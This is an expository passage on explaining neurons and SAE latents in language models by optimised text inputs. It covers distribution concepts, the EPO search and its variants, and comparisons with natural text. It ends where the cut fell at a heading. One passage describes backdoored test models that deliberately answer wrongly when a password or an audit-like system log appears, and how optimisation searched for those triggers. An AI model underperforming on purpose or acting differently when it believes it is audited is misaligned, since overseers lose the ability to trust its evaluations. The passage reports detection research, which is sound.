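# Optimised inputs, the training distribution and the reach of neuron explanations

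## What it means for an activation to lie inside the training distribution

A neural network turns an input, such as a text or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple units called *neurons*. A neuron's *activation* is the single number it puts out for a given input. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained network do, often by producing *neuron explanations*. These describe, usually in words, which inputs activate a neuron or what the neuron does to the output. One such explanation is "active on phrases that introduce an example".

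Every neuron explanation is based on particular inputs. These may be *natural data*, meaning text or images from the source the model learned from, or *optimised inputs*, which a search has built to increase the neuron's activation. Optimised inputs often produce higher activations than any natural example on record. Whether they also show anything about how the neuron ordinarily behaves depends partly on whether they fall "inside the training distribution". Researchers use that phrase in several senses, and in practice an input can fit one sense but not another.

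### Neurons, directions and latents

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) writes a standard neuron as ReLU(Wx + b). The neuron multiplies its inputs x by learned weights W, adds a learned constant b, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the neuron's output separately at each token. "The activation on a sentence" therefore means either the output at a chosen token or the highest output across the sentence.

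A layer's activations are a list of numbers, which define a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A *direction* in that space mixes neurons in fixed proportions. If a direction gives neuron 1 a weight of 0.6 and neuron 2 a weight of 0.8, and an input activates them at 5 and 2, the direction's activation is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6. A single neuron is a direction with one weight of 1 and the rest 0. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used this picture in *Feature Visualization* (2017) to ask whether neurons are the right parts to study. In their experience, random directions often look interpretable too, though less often than neurons.

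One neuron in an image network responded to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. In an experiment in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a layer of known, rarely active neurons was compressed into an ordinary dense layer, and each dense neuron blended about 150 of the originals.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network meant to undo the blend by rewriting the model's activations as a sum of a few directions. Each unit it learns is an *SAE latent*, with its own activation. Whether latents are better units than neurons is unsettled. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) cites standard evaluations in which learned features score as more interpretable than neurons. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE latents,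 and *Sparse Transformer* raises the possibility that latents are artifacts of the method that produced them. This disagreement makes little difference to questions about range, because neurons, directions and latents each assign one number to an input, and one can ask which inputs give which numbers for any of them.

### Two sources of explanations

One way to explain a neuron is to run a large dataset through the network, keep the inputs that activate the neuron most (the *top dataset examples*) and describe what they share. This method is still routine. For example, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses a prompt containing images with regions of high activation overlaid in red, and an instruction to identify the visual property that the overlays consistently highlight.

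The other way is *activation maximisation*, which Erhan, Bengio and colleagues named in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They started from random pixels and repeatedly changed them in whichever direction raised the activation, rather than choosing among existing images. In 2017, Olah and colleagues used this method to produce detailed pictures, calling it feature visualisation, after finding that an unconstrained search yields noise that excites neurons in ways that "don't occur in real life". For text, the search has to swap whole tokens because there is no halfway point between two words.

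A neuron may respond to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, but the photograph alone does not show whether the mower or the grass caused the response. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*, use this case to argue for optimisation. If a search for the lawn-mower neuron's preferred image also produces grass, the grass probably contributes to the response. Dataset examples have the advantage of being natural by construction, which activation maximisation lacked from the start. Erhan and colleagues tried keeping the pixels of their digit images between 0 and 1, as in the real data, but got worse results and let the pixels leave that range.

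### Cross-entropy and perplexity

Researchers usually use a language model's predictions to measure how ordinary a string of text is. At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next. The surprise at that token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats, and *cross-entropy* is the average surprise per token.

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/10 and 1/50. The surprises are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.91 nats, and their average, the cross-entropy, is 2.30. *Perplexity* is e raised to the cross-entropy, here 10. The text was as hard to predict, on average, as draws from ten equally likely tokens.

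Short texts have high cross-entropy because their first tokens have little context before them. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) built optimised texts of 12 tokens for Pythia-12B, an open language model, and compared them with 12-token slices of the Pile, the public collection of English text it was trained on. The slices had a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 1.1, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 40 at the mean and 121 one standard deviation above it. Thompson et al. regard any text with a cross-entropy below 6, roughly two standard deviations above the mean, as reasonably within the distribution.

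### Three questions under one phrase

A cut-off on cross-entropy concerns the text. It leaves open what happens in the network. Someone who calls an activation "inside the training distribution" may be answering any of these questions:

- Is the input one that natural data could contain?
- Is the activation value within the range that natural data produce?
- Is the network's whole internal state, all its activations taken together, one that natural inputs produce?

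A hypothetical model has only two neurons, one active on weekday names and the other on DNA sequences. On natural text, each neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 8, but the two never both exceed 3, because nobody writes about both subjects at once. Here are four inputs with invented activations.

| Input | Weekday neuron | DNA neuron | Natural input? | Natural state? | Natural value for the weekday neuron? |
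| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The shop is closed on Tuesday. | 5 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| closed the lamp Tuesday of of | 5 | 0 | no | yes | yes |
| Friday GATTACA Tuesday CCGTA | 6 | 6 | no | no | yes |
| Tuesday TUESDAY Tues Tuesday | 10 | 0 | no | no | no |

No other pattern of answers is possible, because a natural input by definition puts the network into a natural state, and a natural state contains only natural values. So if an input produces a value that natural data truly never produce, the input must be unnatural. But we can't conclude from an ordinary value that the input is natural, since the garbled second and third inputs both give the weekday neuron an ordinary activation.

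The word "could" in the first question requires a cut-off for how improbable an input can be before it counts as unnatural, because the web contains almost anything, including keyboard-mashing and long lists of weekdays. Moving that cut-off can change the answers to all three questions.

The geometry behind the third row is general. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) consider natural states that fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of one state on the edge with the second coordinate of another can give a point r√2 from the centre, 41% beyond the edge, although natural data produce each coordinate separately. They prove that such combinations can also fall outside nearly every shape other than a box whose sides run parallel to the axes. They study experiments that overwrite activations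 directly, and they consider a departure harmless where the later computation ignores it and "pernicious" where it activates pathways that natural inputs leave unused.

One advantage of an optimised input over those experiments is that its internal state comes from an input. *Steering*, in which a researcher adds a vector to the activations during the computation, does not guarantee this. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt reproduces a steered state. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so their states are scattered points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one of them will almost never produce another.

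Their proof builds on an earlier result that two different prompts almost surely never share a state. That result also shows why an exact match would be too strict a test of naturalness. A newspaper sentence that nobody has written before is still natural, even though it puts the network into a state that nobody has recorded. The third question therefore has to be about closeness to the region that natural states occupy, so a researcher must first choose a measure of distance.

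### The distribution, the training set and the scan

The table relied on complete knowledge of what natural text can do to a neuron, which nobody has. The *training distribution* is the idealised probability distribution from which we treat the training data as drawn. The *training set* is the finite body of data used to train the model. The *scanned sample* is the data a researcher later runs through the trained model, and it is usually far smaller than the training set.

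Pythia is a rare case where the sizes of the dataset, the training run and the scan are all public. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) reports that the standard models were trained on 299.9 billion tokens of the Pile, which holds 334 billion. Up to a tenth of the Pile was therefore never used to train those models, though it comes from the same source as the text that was. Thompson and colleagues scanned 500 million tokens, about one for every 600 in the training run. In their plot of activation against cross-entropy for one neuron, a line separates regions "empirically inside and outside the training distribution". The natural points in that plot are the top 64 examples from the scan.

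Estimating how much a scan could have missed is the same problem medical researchers face when a drug trial records no case of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding that the drug does not cause the side effect, and gives the rule of three instead: after zero events in n cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the event's probability is 3/n. This is because n independent cases all miss an event of probability p with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

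A sample of 500 million tokens contains about 42 million passages of 12 tokens each. If a neuron's activation never exceeds 8 in any of them, the true rate of passages that push it above 8 may still be as high as one in 14 million. The training set is 600 times larger than the sample, so it could contain some 1,800 such passages. This upper limit is too low, because passages from the same document resemble one another, which makes the sample less informative than its size suggests.

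The highest activation found in a scan also tends to rise as the scan covers more text. *Phase Transitions in Learning Driven by Extremal Data* (2026) restates the classical result that the largest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s grows roughly as s√(2 ln n). If a neuron's activations followed this distribution and peaked at 8 in 42 million passages, the expected peak in the whole training set would be near 9.3. If the tail were exponential, the peak would grow in proportion to ln n, and the expected figure would be about 10.9. So the shape of the tail alone can determine whether an activation of 10 is higher than any in the training data or only higher than those found in the scan.

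Extrapolation of this kind can work. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied it to the probability that a query elicits harmful content from a model, fitting the tail to the ten highest scores in a small sample. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. A neuron's activations could be harder to forecast. If the neuron is polysemantic, the scan may miss one of the things it responds to, and the fitted tail would then describe its responses to other things.

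When the natural sample is very small, the comparison puts almost no bound on the activations that natural inputs can produce. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), an image optimised against a model of brain responses produces a predicted response in a face-selective area about four times as large as the response to a photograph of a face. The comparison included only two natural faces, one portrait and one line drawing.

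### A neuron that reaches 10

Suppose a neuron's activation never exceeds 8 on the scanned text but reaches 10 on an optimised input. What can we conclude about the neuron?

Some input certainly takes the neuron to 10. Passages that take it above 8 are rare in text like the scanned text, within the limit set by the rule of three. But natural text may still take the neuron to 10, and the optimised input may itself be natural. Thompson and colleagues found that the misspelling "exmaple" strongly activates a neuron in Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example". People do type "exmaple", but finding it would require scanning a great deal of text.

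An input that drives a neuron to an activation of 10 may not explain why ordinary text drives it to 8 or 3. The "example" neuron responds strongly to "ie for example", where the search has combined phrases that each activate it separately. This optimised input looks like an exaggeration of what the neuron does on ordinary text. Another search might reach the same activation through a pattern that plays no part in ordinary text. Even an exaggeration may still explain only the top of the range. Activations above 5 come mainly from example phrases, but many other prompts also activate the neuron up to that value.

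## How a search builds text that drives a neuron high

A text search has to swap whole tokens, because it can't change a token slightly the way an image search can change a pixel. A language model first replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers, the token's *embedding*, and computes everything else from those lists. A researcher can change a number in an embedding by a hundredth, but the resulting list is no longer the embedding of any token.

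One remedy is to optimise the embedding freely and then round it to the nearest real token. *What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020) adapted feature visualisation to BERT, an early language model from Google. Thompson and colleagues cite it as evidence that rounding can leave the neuron with very little activation.

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, compared free vectors with real words as inputs for 924 neurons in BERT. For each neuron, they optimised one free vector in place of a word, and separately tried every entry in the vocabulary. The free vectors reached a mean activation of 42.5, against 1.28 for the best real words. The cosine similarity between a free vector and its nearest word, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.12.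 For comparison, "sofa" and "unit" score 0.15. For 99.7% of the neurons, the nearest word was not the one that activated the neuron most, so rounding a free vector to its nearest word would usually pick the wrong word as well as lose the activation.

Baeumel and colleagues infer that words drive a neuron to only about 3% of its potential, and that explanations based on words are therefore doubtful. This is questionable, because BERT never receives free vectors, which aren't tied to words, when it reads text. The other 97% may be irrelevant to what the neuron does with language.

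The gap persists in newer models. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a search for 20 tokens that, placed after a prompt, reproduce a target activation associated with German output. When 20 free vectors replaced the tokens, Gemma-2-2B produced German on 97% of 30 prompts and Qwen3-1.7B on 93%. The token search did not match these rates. The target activation was reachable, and the restriction to real tokens limited the search.

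### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

The method of Thompson and colleagues, *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization* (EPO), works with real tokens throughout. It gives a prompt t the score

L(t) = f(t) − λ × CE(t),

where f(t) is the activation and CE(t) is the mean cross-entropy per token. The weight λ is the amount of activation the search will give up to lower the cross-entropy by one nat. Without the second term the search produces gibberish, since almost all strings of tokens are gibberish.

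The best λ differs from neuron to neuron, so EPO keeps a *population* of prompts, one for each of several values of λ. Thompson and colleagues used eight values between 0.1 and 10, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. A second model can supply the cross-entropy if it splits text into the same tokens, and they found that using a larger model for this yields prompts that people understand more easily.

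EPO still uses a gradient to choose which tokens to try. A *one-hot vector* represents a token as a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the table of embeddings gives the same embedding as looking the token up, but unlike the look-up, the multiplication has a derivative. The gradient then contains a slope for every vocabulary token at every position. If the slope is 0.2 for the current token and 1.1 for a candidate, the estimated gain from the swap is 0.9.

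With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 12-token prompt has about 600,000 possible single swaps, and one gradient computation gives an estimate for all of them. The estimates are rough, because a slope describes a tiny change and a swap is a complete one. EPO therefore uses them only to draw up a shortlist. Starting from eight prompts of 12 random tokens, each round goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the score for each prompt, and shortlist the 512 most promising tokens at each position.
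2. Make 32 children from each prompt. Each child differs from its parent at one randomly chosen position, which receives a token from the shortlist.
3. Run the model on all 256 children to find their actual activations and cross-entropies.
4. For each of the eight weights, keep the child with the highest score. The same child may fill several places, and Thompson and colleagues found that forbidding this worked substantially worse.

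The search ran for 300 rounds and evaluated 76,800 candidates. Every 30 rounds, it restarted the population by drawing a random λ between 0.667 and 6, keeping the prompt that scored best under that λ, and discarding the other seven. A restart temporarily worsens the *Pareto frontier*, the set of prompts for which no other found prompt has both higher activation and lower cross-entropy, but ten rounds later the whole frontier is typically better than before the restart.

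With one population member and λ = 0, EPO reduces to *Greedy Coordinate Gradient* (GCG), an earlier search that raises its target without regard to fluency.

### Choosing a prompt with λ

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO once on neuron 2 of layer 12 in Pythia-12B and published the seven prompts on the run's Pareto frontier. The table shows their scores under the scoring rule. For example, the first prompt has a cross-entropy of ln 57.22 = 4.05, so its score at λ = 1 is 4.61 − 4.05 = 0.56. The highest score for each value of λ is in bold.

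| Prompt | Activation | Perplexity | Cross-entropy | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.61 | 57.22 | 4.05 | **0.56** | 2.59 | 4.21 |
| 2 | 4.95 | 84.56 | 4.44 | 0.51 | 2.73 | 4.51 |
| 3 | 5.11 | 106.07 | 4.66 | 0.45 | **2.78** | 4.64 |
| 4 | 6.00 | 642.16 | 6.46 | −0.46 | 2.77 | 5.35 |
| 5 | 6.32 | 1,297.21 | 7.17 | −0.85 | 2.74 | 5.60 |
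| 6 | 6.75 | 5,928.34 | 8.69 | −1.94 | 2.41 | **5.88** |
| 7 | 6.78 | 14,558.60 | 9.59 | −2.81 | 1.99 | 5.82 |

At λ = 0.5, prompt 3 scores only slightly higher than prompt 4. Prompt 4 has 0.89 more activation and 1.80 nats more cross-entropy, an activation gain of 0.49 per nat, so it scores higher than prompt 3 once λ falls below 0.49. Prompt 7 has only 0.03 more activation than prompt 6 and 0.90 nats more cross-entropy, so it has the best score only when λ is below about 0.033, which is smaller than any weight in the population.

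The eight weights Thompson and colleagues used were roughly 0.10, 0.19, 0.37, 0.72, 1.39, 2.68, 5.18 and 10. If these seven prompts were the only candidates, the two smallest weights would select prompt 6, and the next two would select prompts 5 and 2 respectively. The four largest would all select prompt 1, so half of the next generation would descend from it.

Prompt 1 reads "KESTON has not escaped entirely un", and prompt 6 reads "WESTINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un". All seven prompts contain "not", "escaped" and "entirely" and end in "un", perhaps the start of "unscathed". The extra activation comes mostly from changes to the earlier words, which become noise as λ falls. A reader would probably guess the same explanation from prompt 1 as from prompt 7, although only the first three prompts have a cross-entropy below 6, the limit Thompson and colleagues set for text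 within the distribution.

### Changes that need several swaps at once

EPO changes one token at a time, so it can get stuck at a *local optimum*, a prompt that any single swap would make worse even though changing several tokens together would make it better. Thompson and colleagues say that words made of two tokens are a common cause.

Suppose a neuron responds to "giraffe", which the model splits into "gir" and "affe". Inserting either piece alone raises the cross-entropy by 0.5 and leaves the activation unchanged. Inserting both raises the cross-entropy by 0.1 and the activation by 3. At λ = 1, inserting one piece therefore lowers the score by 0.5, while inserting both raises it by 2.9. EPO can reach the pair only through a prompt that contains just one piece, and the selection step tends to discard such prompts.

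Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, built two variants of EPO that can make larger changes to a prompt. Every 50 rounds, *EPO-Assist* sends the current prompts, ranked by activation, to the language model GPT-4o, with instructions to write grammatical paraphrases of the best ones and new texts based on what the high-ranking prompts have in common. These texts join the population, and the token swaps continue. This helps when a prompt already contains the right words in a garbled order, since repairing the grammar means changing many tokens together.

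Every 15 rounds, the other variant, *EPO-Inpainting*, freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations, and each remaining token with a probability of one quarter. LLaDA then replaces the rest. It is a *diffusion language model*, which can fill a gap using the text on both sides, whereas an ordinary language model uses only the text before it. In a 36-token prompt, about 16 tokens stay and about 20 change at once. This lets the search move away from prompts where no single swap could make the context around a strongly activating word fluent.

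The gains over plain EPO were modest. Graham and colleagues tested the methods on 102 SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B, counting only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. EPO-Inpainting reached a higher peak activation than plain EPO on 60% of latents and a lower one on 37%. EPO-Assist did better on 57% and worse on 38%, but the 95% confidence interval for the 57% is 47% to 66%, so it may have no real advantage. When they optimised the mean activation over the whole text instead of the peak, EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on only 54% of latents and EPO-Assist on only 49%.

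Without the gradient search, GPT-4o did worse than plain EPO on 97% of the latents compared, even when given the top dataset examples and a description of the latent.

A search also needs partly correct text to score higher than text that is entirely wrong. Graham and colleagues trained models to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a password, then used plain EPO to look for text that made wrong answers more likely. EPO recovered one-token passwords in 5.1% of cases and never recovered passwords of two or three tokens. Half a password had no effect on the answers, so nothing guided the search from a partial password to the full one.

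In another model, the trigger was any system log suggesting that the model was under audit. EPO again failed when it optimised the answers. The researchers then used examples of the trigger to train a detector on the model's activations, and ran EPO on the detector's direction. The resulting texts almost always produced wrong answers. The same difference should matter for neurons. The search can follow a neuron's weak response to part of a phrase, but it faces the password problem again if the neuron responds only to the complete phrase.

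### Dependence on the random start

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example", changing only the random starting prompts. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6. The highest activation a search finds is therefore only a lower bound on what the neuron can reach. Many unrelated prompts activate this neuron up to about 5, so someone who did a single run and got 2.4 could easily have reached the wrong explanation.

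In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) investigated why the results vary so much. When they repeated GCG from identical starts on 50 SAE latents, most of them difficult, the final activations typically differed by 20% of the latent's highest activation on natural text. The choice of starting text also affected the results, with text generated by a language model leading to a higher activation than random tokens in 62% of comparisons.

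The gradient estimate is part of the problem. Among the 1,024 tokens it ranked highest, those near the top were hardly more likely to raise the activation than those near the bottom, although the largest gains clustered near the top. The estimate also understated the gains from many useful swaps, especially swaps to punctuation and formatting tokens.

ADAPT relies less on the starting prompt and the gradient. It begins with a *beam search*, which grows many prompts from single tokens by adding likely next tokens or inserting tokens in the middle, keeping the best prompts at each step. It then draws about half of its token swaps from the gradient shortlist and half from the model's predictions. Three groups of prompts evolve separately, so prompts that succeed early in one group can't take over the whole population. On 486 latents in Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG for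 70% of the latents and a higher activation than EPO for 79%.

In the same comparison, GCG beat EPO on 63% of latents, whereas in ContextBench EPO beat GCG on 92%. The two results are compatible because the comparisons used different methods. Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activation and took the best of six independent GCG prompts. They also gave EPO 50 rounds, a sixth of the number Thompson and colleagues had used. Graham and colleagues counted only reasonably fluent texts, which excluded more than half of GCG's output.

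Cardoso and colleagues also tested whether a fluency penalty improves the search, perhaps by steering it away from local optima full of gibberish. Adding the penalty to GCG lowered the activations the search reached, and heavier penalties lowered them further. The penalty does keep text closer to ordinary language, but at λ = 1, three raters found the resulting prompts no easier to interpret than those from plain GCG.

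### Cost

One EPO run on Pythia-12B took about 200 seconds on a single graphics processor. At that rate, 60 runs on one neuron take more than three hours, and one run on each of a thousand neurons takes about 56 hours, but a dataset scan can record thousands of neurons in a single pass. Going by the timings that Graham and colleagues report, the additions in ContextBench increase the running time by about 13% for GPT-4o and about 3% for LLaDA.

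In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (November 2026) trained a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B to write text for any direction they supply. They add the direction to the copy's activations and run the text it generates through the original model. The copy's reward is the highest cosine similarity between the direction and the original model's activations at any scored token. Most of the computation happens during training, and the trained copy needs no new search for each direction.

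The comparison used internal states that the original model had produced while reading web pages. On the 64 targets where every method was run, the best of eight texts from the trained writer had an average similarity of 0.81, against 0.40 for EPO and 0.39 for GCG. Writing 64 texts took 3.4 seconds of processor time per target, compared with 932 for EPO and 275 for GCG, excluding the time spent training the writer. On these targets, both token searches also did worse than picking the best passage from 10 million tokens of web text, so a token search can miss better texts that already exist. But matching a whole internal state is harder than activating one neuron, and each search had only one random start, so the result doesn't show that EPO would do worse than a scan of existing text on a single neuron.

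The trained writer also fails on some latents. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried it on 512 SAE latents, 6.5% stayed inactive on all 64 texts it wrote for them. The failures were concentrated among rare latents and those that depend on position in the text, and included 29% of the latents for lists and tables. A language model that had seen natural examples could write text that activated these latents, so suitable inputs exist. The writer's texts were also repetitive. By a standard measure of diversity, eight texts for the same latent were equivalent to only 2.2 distinct texts, compared with 2.9 for eight passages from a scan.

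## Comparing optimised and natural text by activation and cross-entropy

An optimised prompt's high activation is easier to judge next to natural text that is equally hard to predict. A researcher can compare them by plotting each text's cross-entropy on the horizontal axis and the neuron's activation on the vertical axis. If an optimised prompt lands inside the region filled by natural examples, natural text of similar fluency activates the neuron about as strongly. If it lands above that region, the scan of natural text found no example of similar fluency that did so.

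### Drawing the natural region

The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut a corpus into passages of the same length as the optimised prompts, and run each passage through the model on its own.
2. Record each passage's activation and cross-entropy.
3. Divide the cross-entropy axis into narrow intervals, mark the highest natural activation in each, and join the marks. This line is the region's upper *envelope*.
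4. Add the optimised prompts to the plot.

The optimised and natural texts have to be the same length because short texts have a higher average cross-entropy per token. Suppose the first token has a cross-entropy of 9 nats and every later one has 3. Twelve tokens then average 3.5 nats and 36 tokens average 3.17, even though the writing is equally fluent. Length also affects activations, because a neuron's activation can depend on all the earlier text. That can be hundreds of words partway through a web page, but it is only eleven tokens at the end of a 12-token prompt.

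The envelope is more reliable at cross-entropies where natural text is common. If the cross-entropies of 12-token slices of the Pile are normally distributed, with the mean of 3.7 and standard deviation of 1.1 that Thompson and colleagues measured, a scan of 500 million tokens contains about 14 million slices within half a nat of 4, but only about 11,000 within half a nat of 8. The highest natural activation found near 8 will tend to be lower just because there are far fewer slices to search. A gap between optimised and natural text is therefore more informative at a cross-entropy of 4 than at 8.

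### The "example" neuron in Pythia-12B

Thompson and colleagues drew a map of this kind for the "example" neuron, neuron 5 of layer 10. The natural points are the top 64 examples from their scan of 500 million tokens, and the optimised points come from 60 runs of EPO.

The optimised prompts cover the region of the natural examples and extend well beyond it, towards higher activations and cross-entropies. At a cross-entropy of 4, close to the average for the Pile, they reach activations 1 to 1.5 units above the natural ones, so the search found higher activations than the scan without resorting to gibberish.

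The search needed many attempts. Results varied widely between runs, and the map pools all 60, so its upper edge comes from the runs that happened to do best. Together the runs evaluated 4.6 million candidate prompts, or about 55 million tokens. That is a ninth of the number of tokens in the scan, though the search also had to compute gradients.

The prompts below are some of those Thompson and colleagues published for this neuron. The last column shows how many standard deviations each prompt's cross-entropy is from the Pile's mean.

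| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Distance from the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example | 7.34 | 3.48 | −0.2 |
| priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if | 6.71 | 3.81 | +0.1 |
| company-phone-number,email-address Exsample | 5.04 | 3.89 | +0.2 |
| Jenni Maree, use the percent (so if | 6.52 | 4.95 | +1.1 |
| Select Correspond with Source ( For exampl, | 8.06 | 6.85 | +2.9 |
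| arrows kindly headed link to a topic, for EX'd example | 8.85 | 7.25 | +3.2 |
| Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example | 10.13 | 7.68 | +3.6 |
| following column: Thedate\*KKril%). example, | 10.16 | 8.16 | +4.1 |

The first prompt is slightly easier to predict than an average passage from the Pile, and it could come from a two-way radio manual. The last two prompts raise activation by nearly 3 units and cross-entropy by more than 4 nats. In both, the key phrase is still ordinary, and most of the strange wording comes before it.

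Strange wording doesn't always coincide with high cross-entropy. Thompson and colleagues class the phrase "ie example, if" as adversarial, yet the prompt that contains it has a cross-entropy close to the mean, as does a prompt with the misspelling "Exsample". Conversely, the neuron responds to the natural Spanish word "ejemplo" in a prompt with a cross-entropy of 9.66.

Thompson and colleagues draw a line on their plot between the regions inside and outside the training distribution. They describe it as schematic and give no formula for it. The line can't be read as an exact envelope, because the scan kept only the 64 highest activations overall. A natural passage with a cross-entropy of 7 and a moderate activation would be missing from the plot even if the scan had found it. Keeping the top examples in each interval of cross-entropy would fill in these gaps.

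Unlike the cut-off near 6, which sorts texts by fluency alone, the line also takes activation into account. A prompt with a cross-entropy of 4 and an activation 1.5 units above the natural examples passes the cut-off but lies outside the natural region.

EPO also found prompts that activated neuron 1000 of layer 3, which has no clear meaning, more strongly than any natural example in the scan. The top natural example had an activation of 4.6 at a cross-entropy of 4.3. The EPO prompts had little in common. Some contained words for components, such as "nodal" and "subsystem", others contained list markers such as "1:", and the word "depending" also had a strong effect. An activation above the natural range therefore does not show that the search has isolated a single pattern.

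### Random directions

Two neurons are a small sample, but Thompson and colleagues also ran a broader test on directions in the *residual stream*, the list of numbers that each layer of the model reads and adds to. In Pythia-12B, this list has 5,120 entries per token. At each of seven layers, they drew 50 random directions and looked for text whose residual stream aligned with each one as strongly as possible.

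They compared EPO with two other sources of text, a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile and a set of 1,024 prompts made of random tokens. Some directions are much easier to align with than others, so raw alignments aren't comparable. The random prompts solve this by giving each direction its own scale:

z = (a − μ) / σ,

where a is the alignment of a text, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the alignments of the 1,024 random prompts. For a sense of scale, the best of 1,024 draws from a normal distribution has a z of about 3.2 on average.

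For random directions, EPO reached the highest alignments when cross-entropy was not limited. When Thompson and colleagues kept only optimised prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the scan of natural text reached slightly higher alignments than EPO, although the results were broadly similar. EPO's advantage over natural text therefore came from prompts with a cross-entropy of 6 or more.

Fluent prompts still came reasonably close to the best ones. The most fluent prompts within three of these standard deviations of the highest alignment had cross-entropies distributed much like those of text in the Pile.

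EPO may have beaten natural text at ordinary cross-entropy on the "example" neuron but not on the directions because the neuron had more runs. Its 60 runs together evaluated about a ninth as many tokens as the scan they were compared with. Thompson and colleagues mention no repeated runs for the directions, and a single run evaluates about 0.9 million tokens, less than a hundredth of the 100 million in the scan. The neuron's runs varied so much, even among fluent prompts, that a typical single run might well have lost to the scan there too. The size of the scan can't explain the difference, since EPO had to beat a scan five times larger on the neuron.

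The researchers also applied the cross-entropy limit of 6 only to optimised text, reasoning that natural text is in the distribution by definition. That is reasonable, but it means the scan can reach a higher activation than the search by using unusual passages that the limit ruled out for the search. If cross-entropies in the Pile are normally distributed, about 2% of 12-token slices are above 6, or some 150,000 in a scan of this size.

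The neuron and the random direction also differ as targets. Training shaped the neuron, and several separate phrases each raise its activation, so a search can pack them into one prompt more tightly than a writer would. Training did not shape the random direction to detect anything in particular, so there may be no such phrases to combine, and a large collection of varied text may be as good a source of high activations as any. The neuron could also be unusual among neurons, because its behaviour is easy to describe.

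If the number of runs is what matters, EPO should beat natural text below the cut-off when given 60 runs on each direction. If the nature of the target is what matters, EPO should beat natural text on most neurons or latents even with a few runs.

### ContextBench

Graham and colleagues come close to the second of these tests, with three runs per latent. Their benchmark contains 205 hand-picked SAE latents from the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They left out latents active on more than 2% or less than 0.001% of tokens. The chosen latents vary in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether the activation is concentrated on one token or spread over a passage. Each of the 27 combinations of low, medium and high on these three scales has at least two latents.

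For each latent, EPO ran for 150 rounds from each of three random snippets of web text and produced prompts of 36 tokens. The natural examples came from Neuronpedia, a public database that lists the top dataset examples for many latents. From each source, Graham and colleagues took the highest-activating text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9.

EPO beat the top corpus examples on 95.1% of the latents compared, though the appendix gives 95.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 91.8% to 99.0%. The appendix figure is probably right, because it and the 4.1% of latents on which the corpus won add up to 100%. Those two percentages fit 94 wins and 4 losses. The detailed results cover only the 102 latents from Gemma, so the test is about half as large as the benchmark.

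Within the band, EPO's prompts often beat the corpus examples by a wide margin, and their activation averaged 3.1 times the highest recorded corpus activation. GCG, which searches without a fluency penalty, beat the corpus examples on 69% of latents. GPT-4o, which wrote new texts after seeing the corpus examples, beat them on only 17%.

The 3.1 needs some caution. Graham and colleagues divided every activation by the latent's highest activation on corpus text, so no corpus example should score above 1, but one scores 35.4. The activation and the maximum must come from different measurements, at least for that latent. The win rates are more reliable because both sides of each comparison are divided by the same maximum, but they still depend on whether the corpus texts were long enough to activate the latent as they did in their original documents.

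The gap between EPO and the corpus was larger for latents that respond to many different words. This fits the idea that a search gets higher activations by combining triggers. If only one word activates a latent, natural text already contains that word, and a search can improve only the words around it. Judging by its top corpus examples, one of the broader latents seemed to respond to recent celebrities, but EPO got higher activations with famous people from the past.

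The 95% result is for peak activation, which depends on a single token. When Graham and colleagues instead optimised and scored the mean activation over the whole text, EPO beat the corpus examples on only 67% of latents, and the variant with inpainting on 50%. Neuronpedia had selected those examples for their peak activation, so examples selected for their mean would presumably have done even better.

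### How much the band matters

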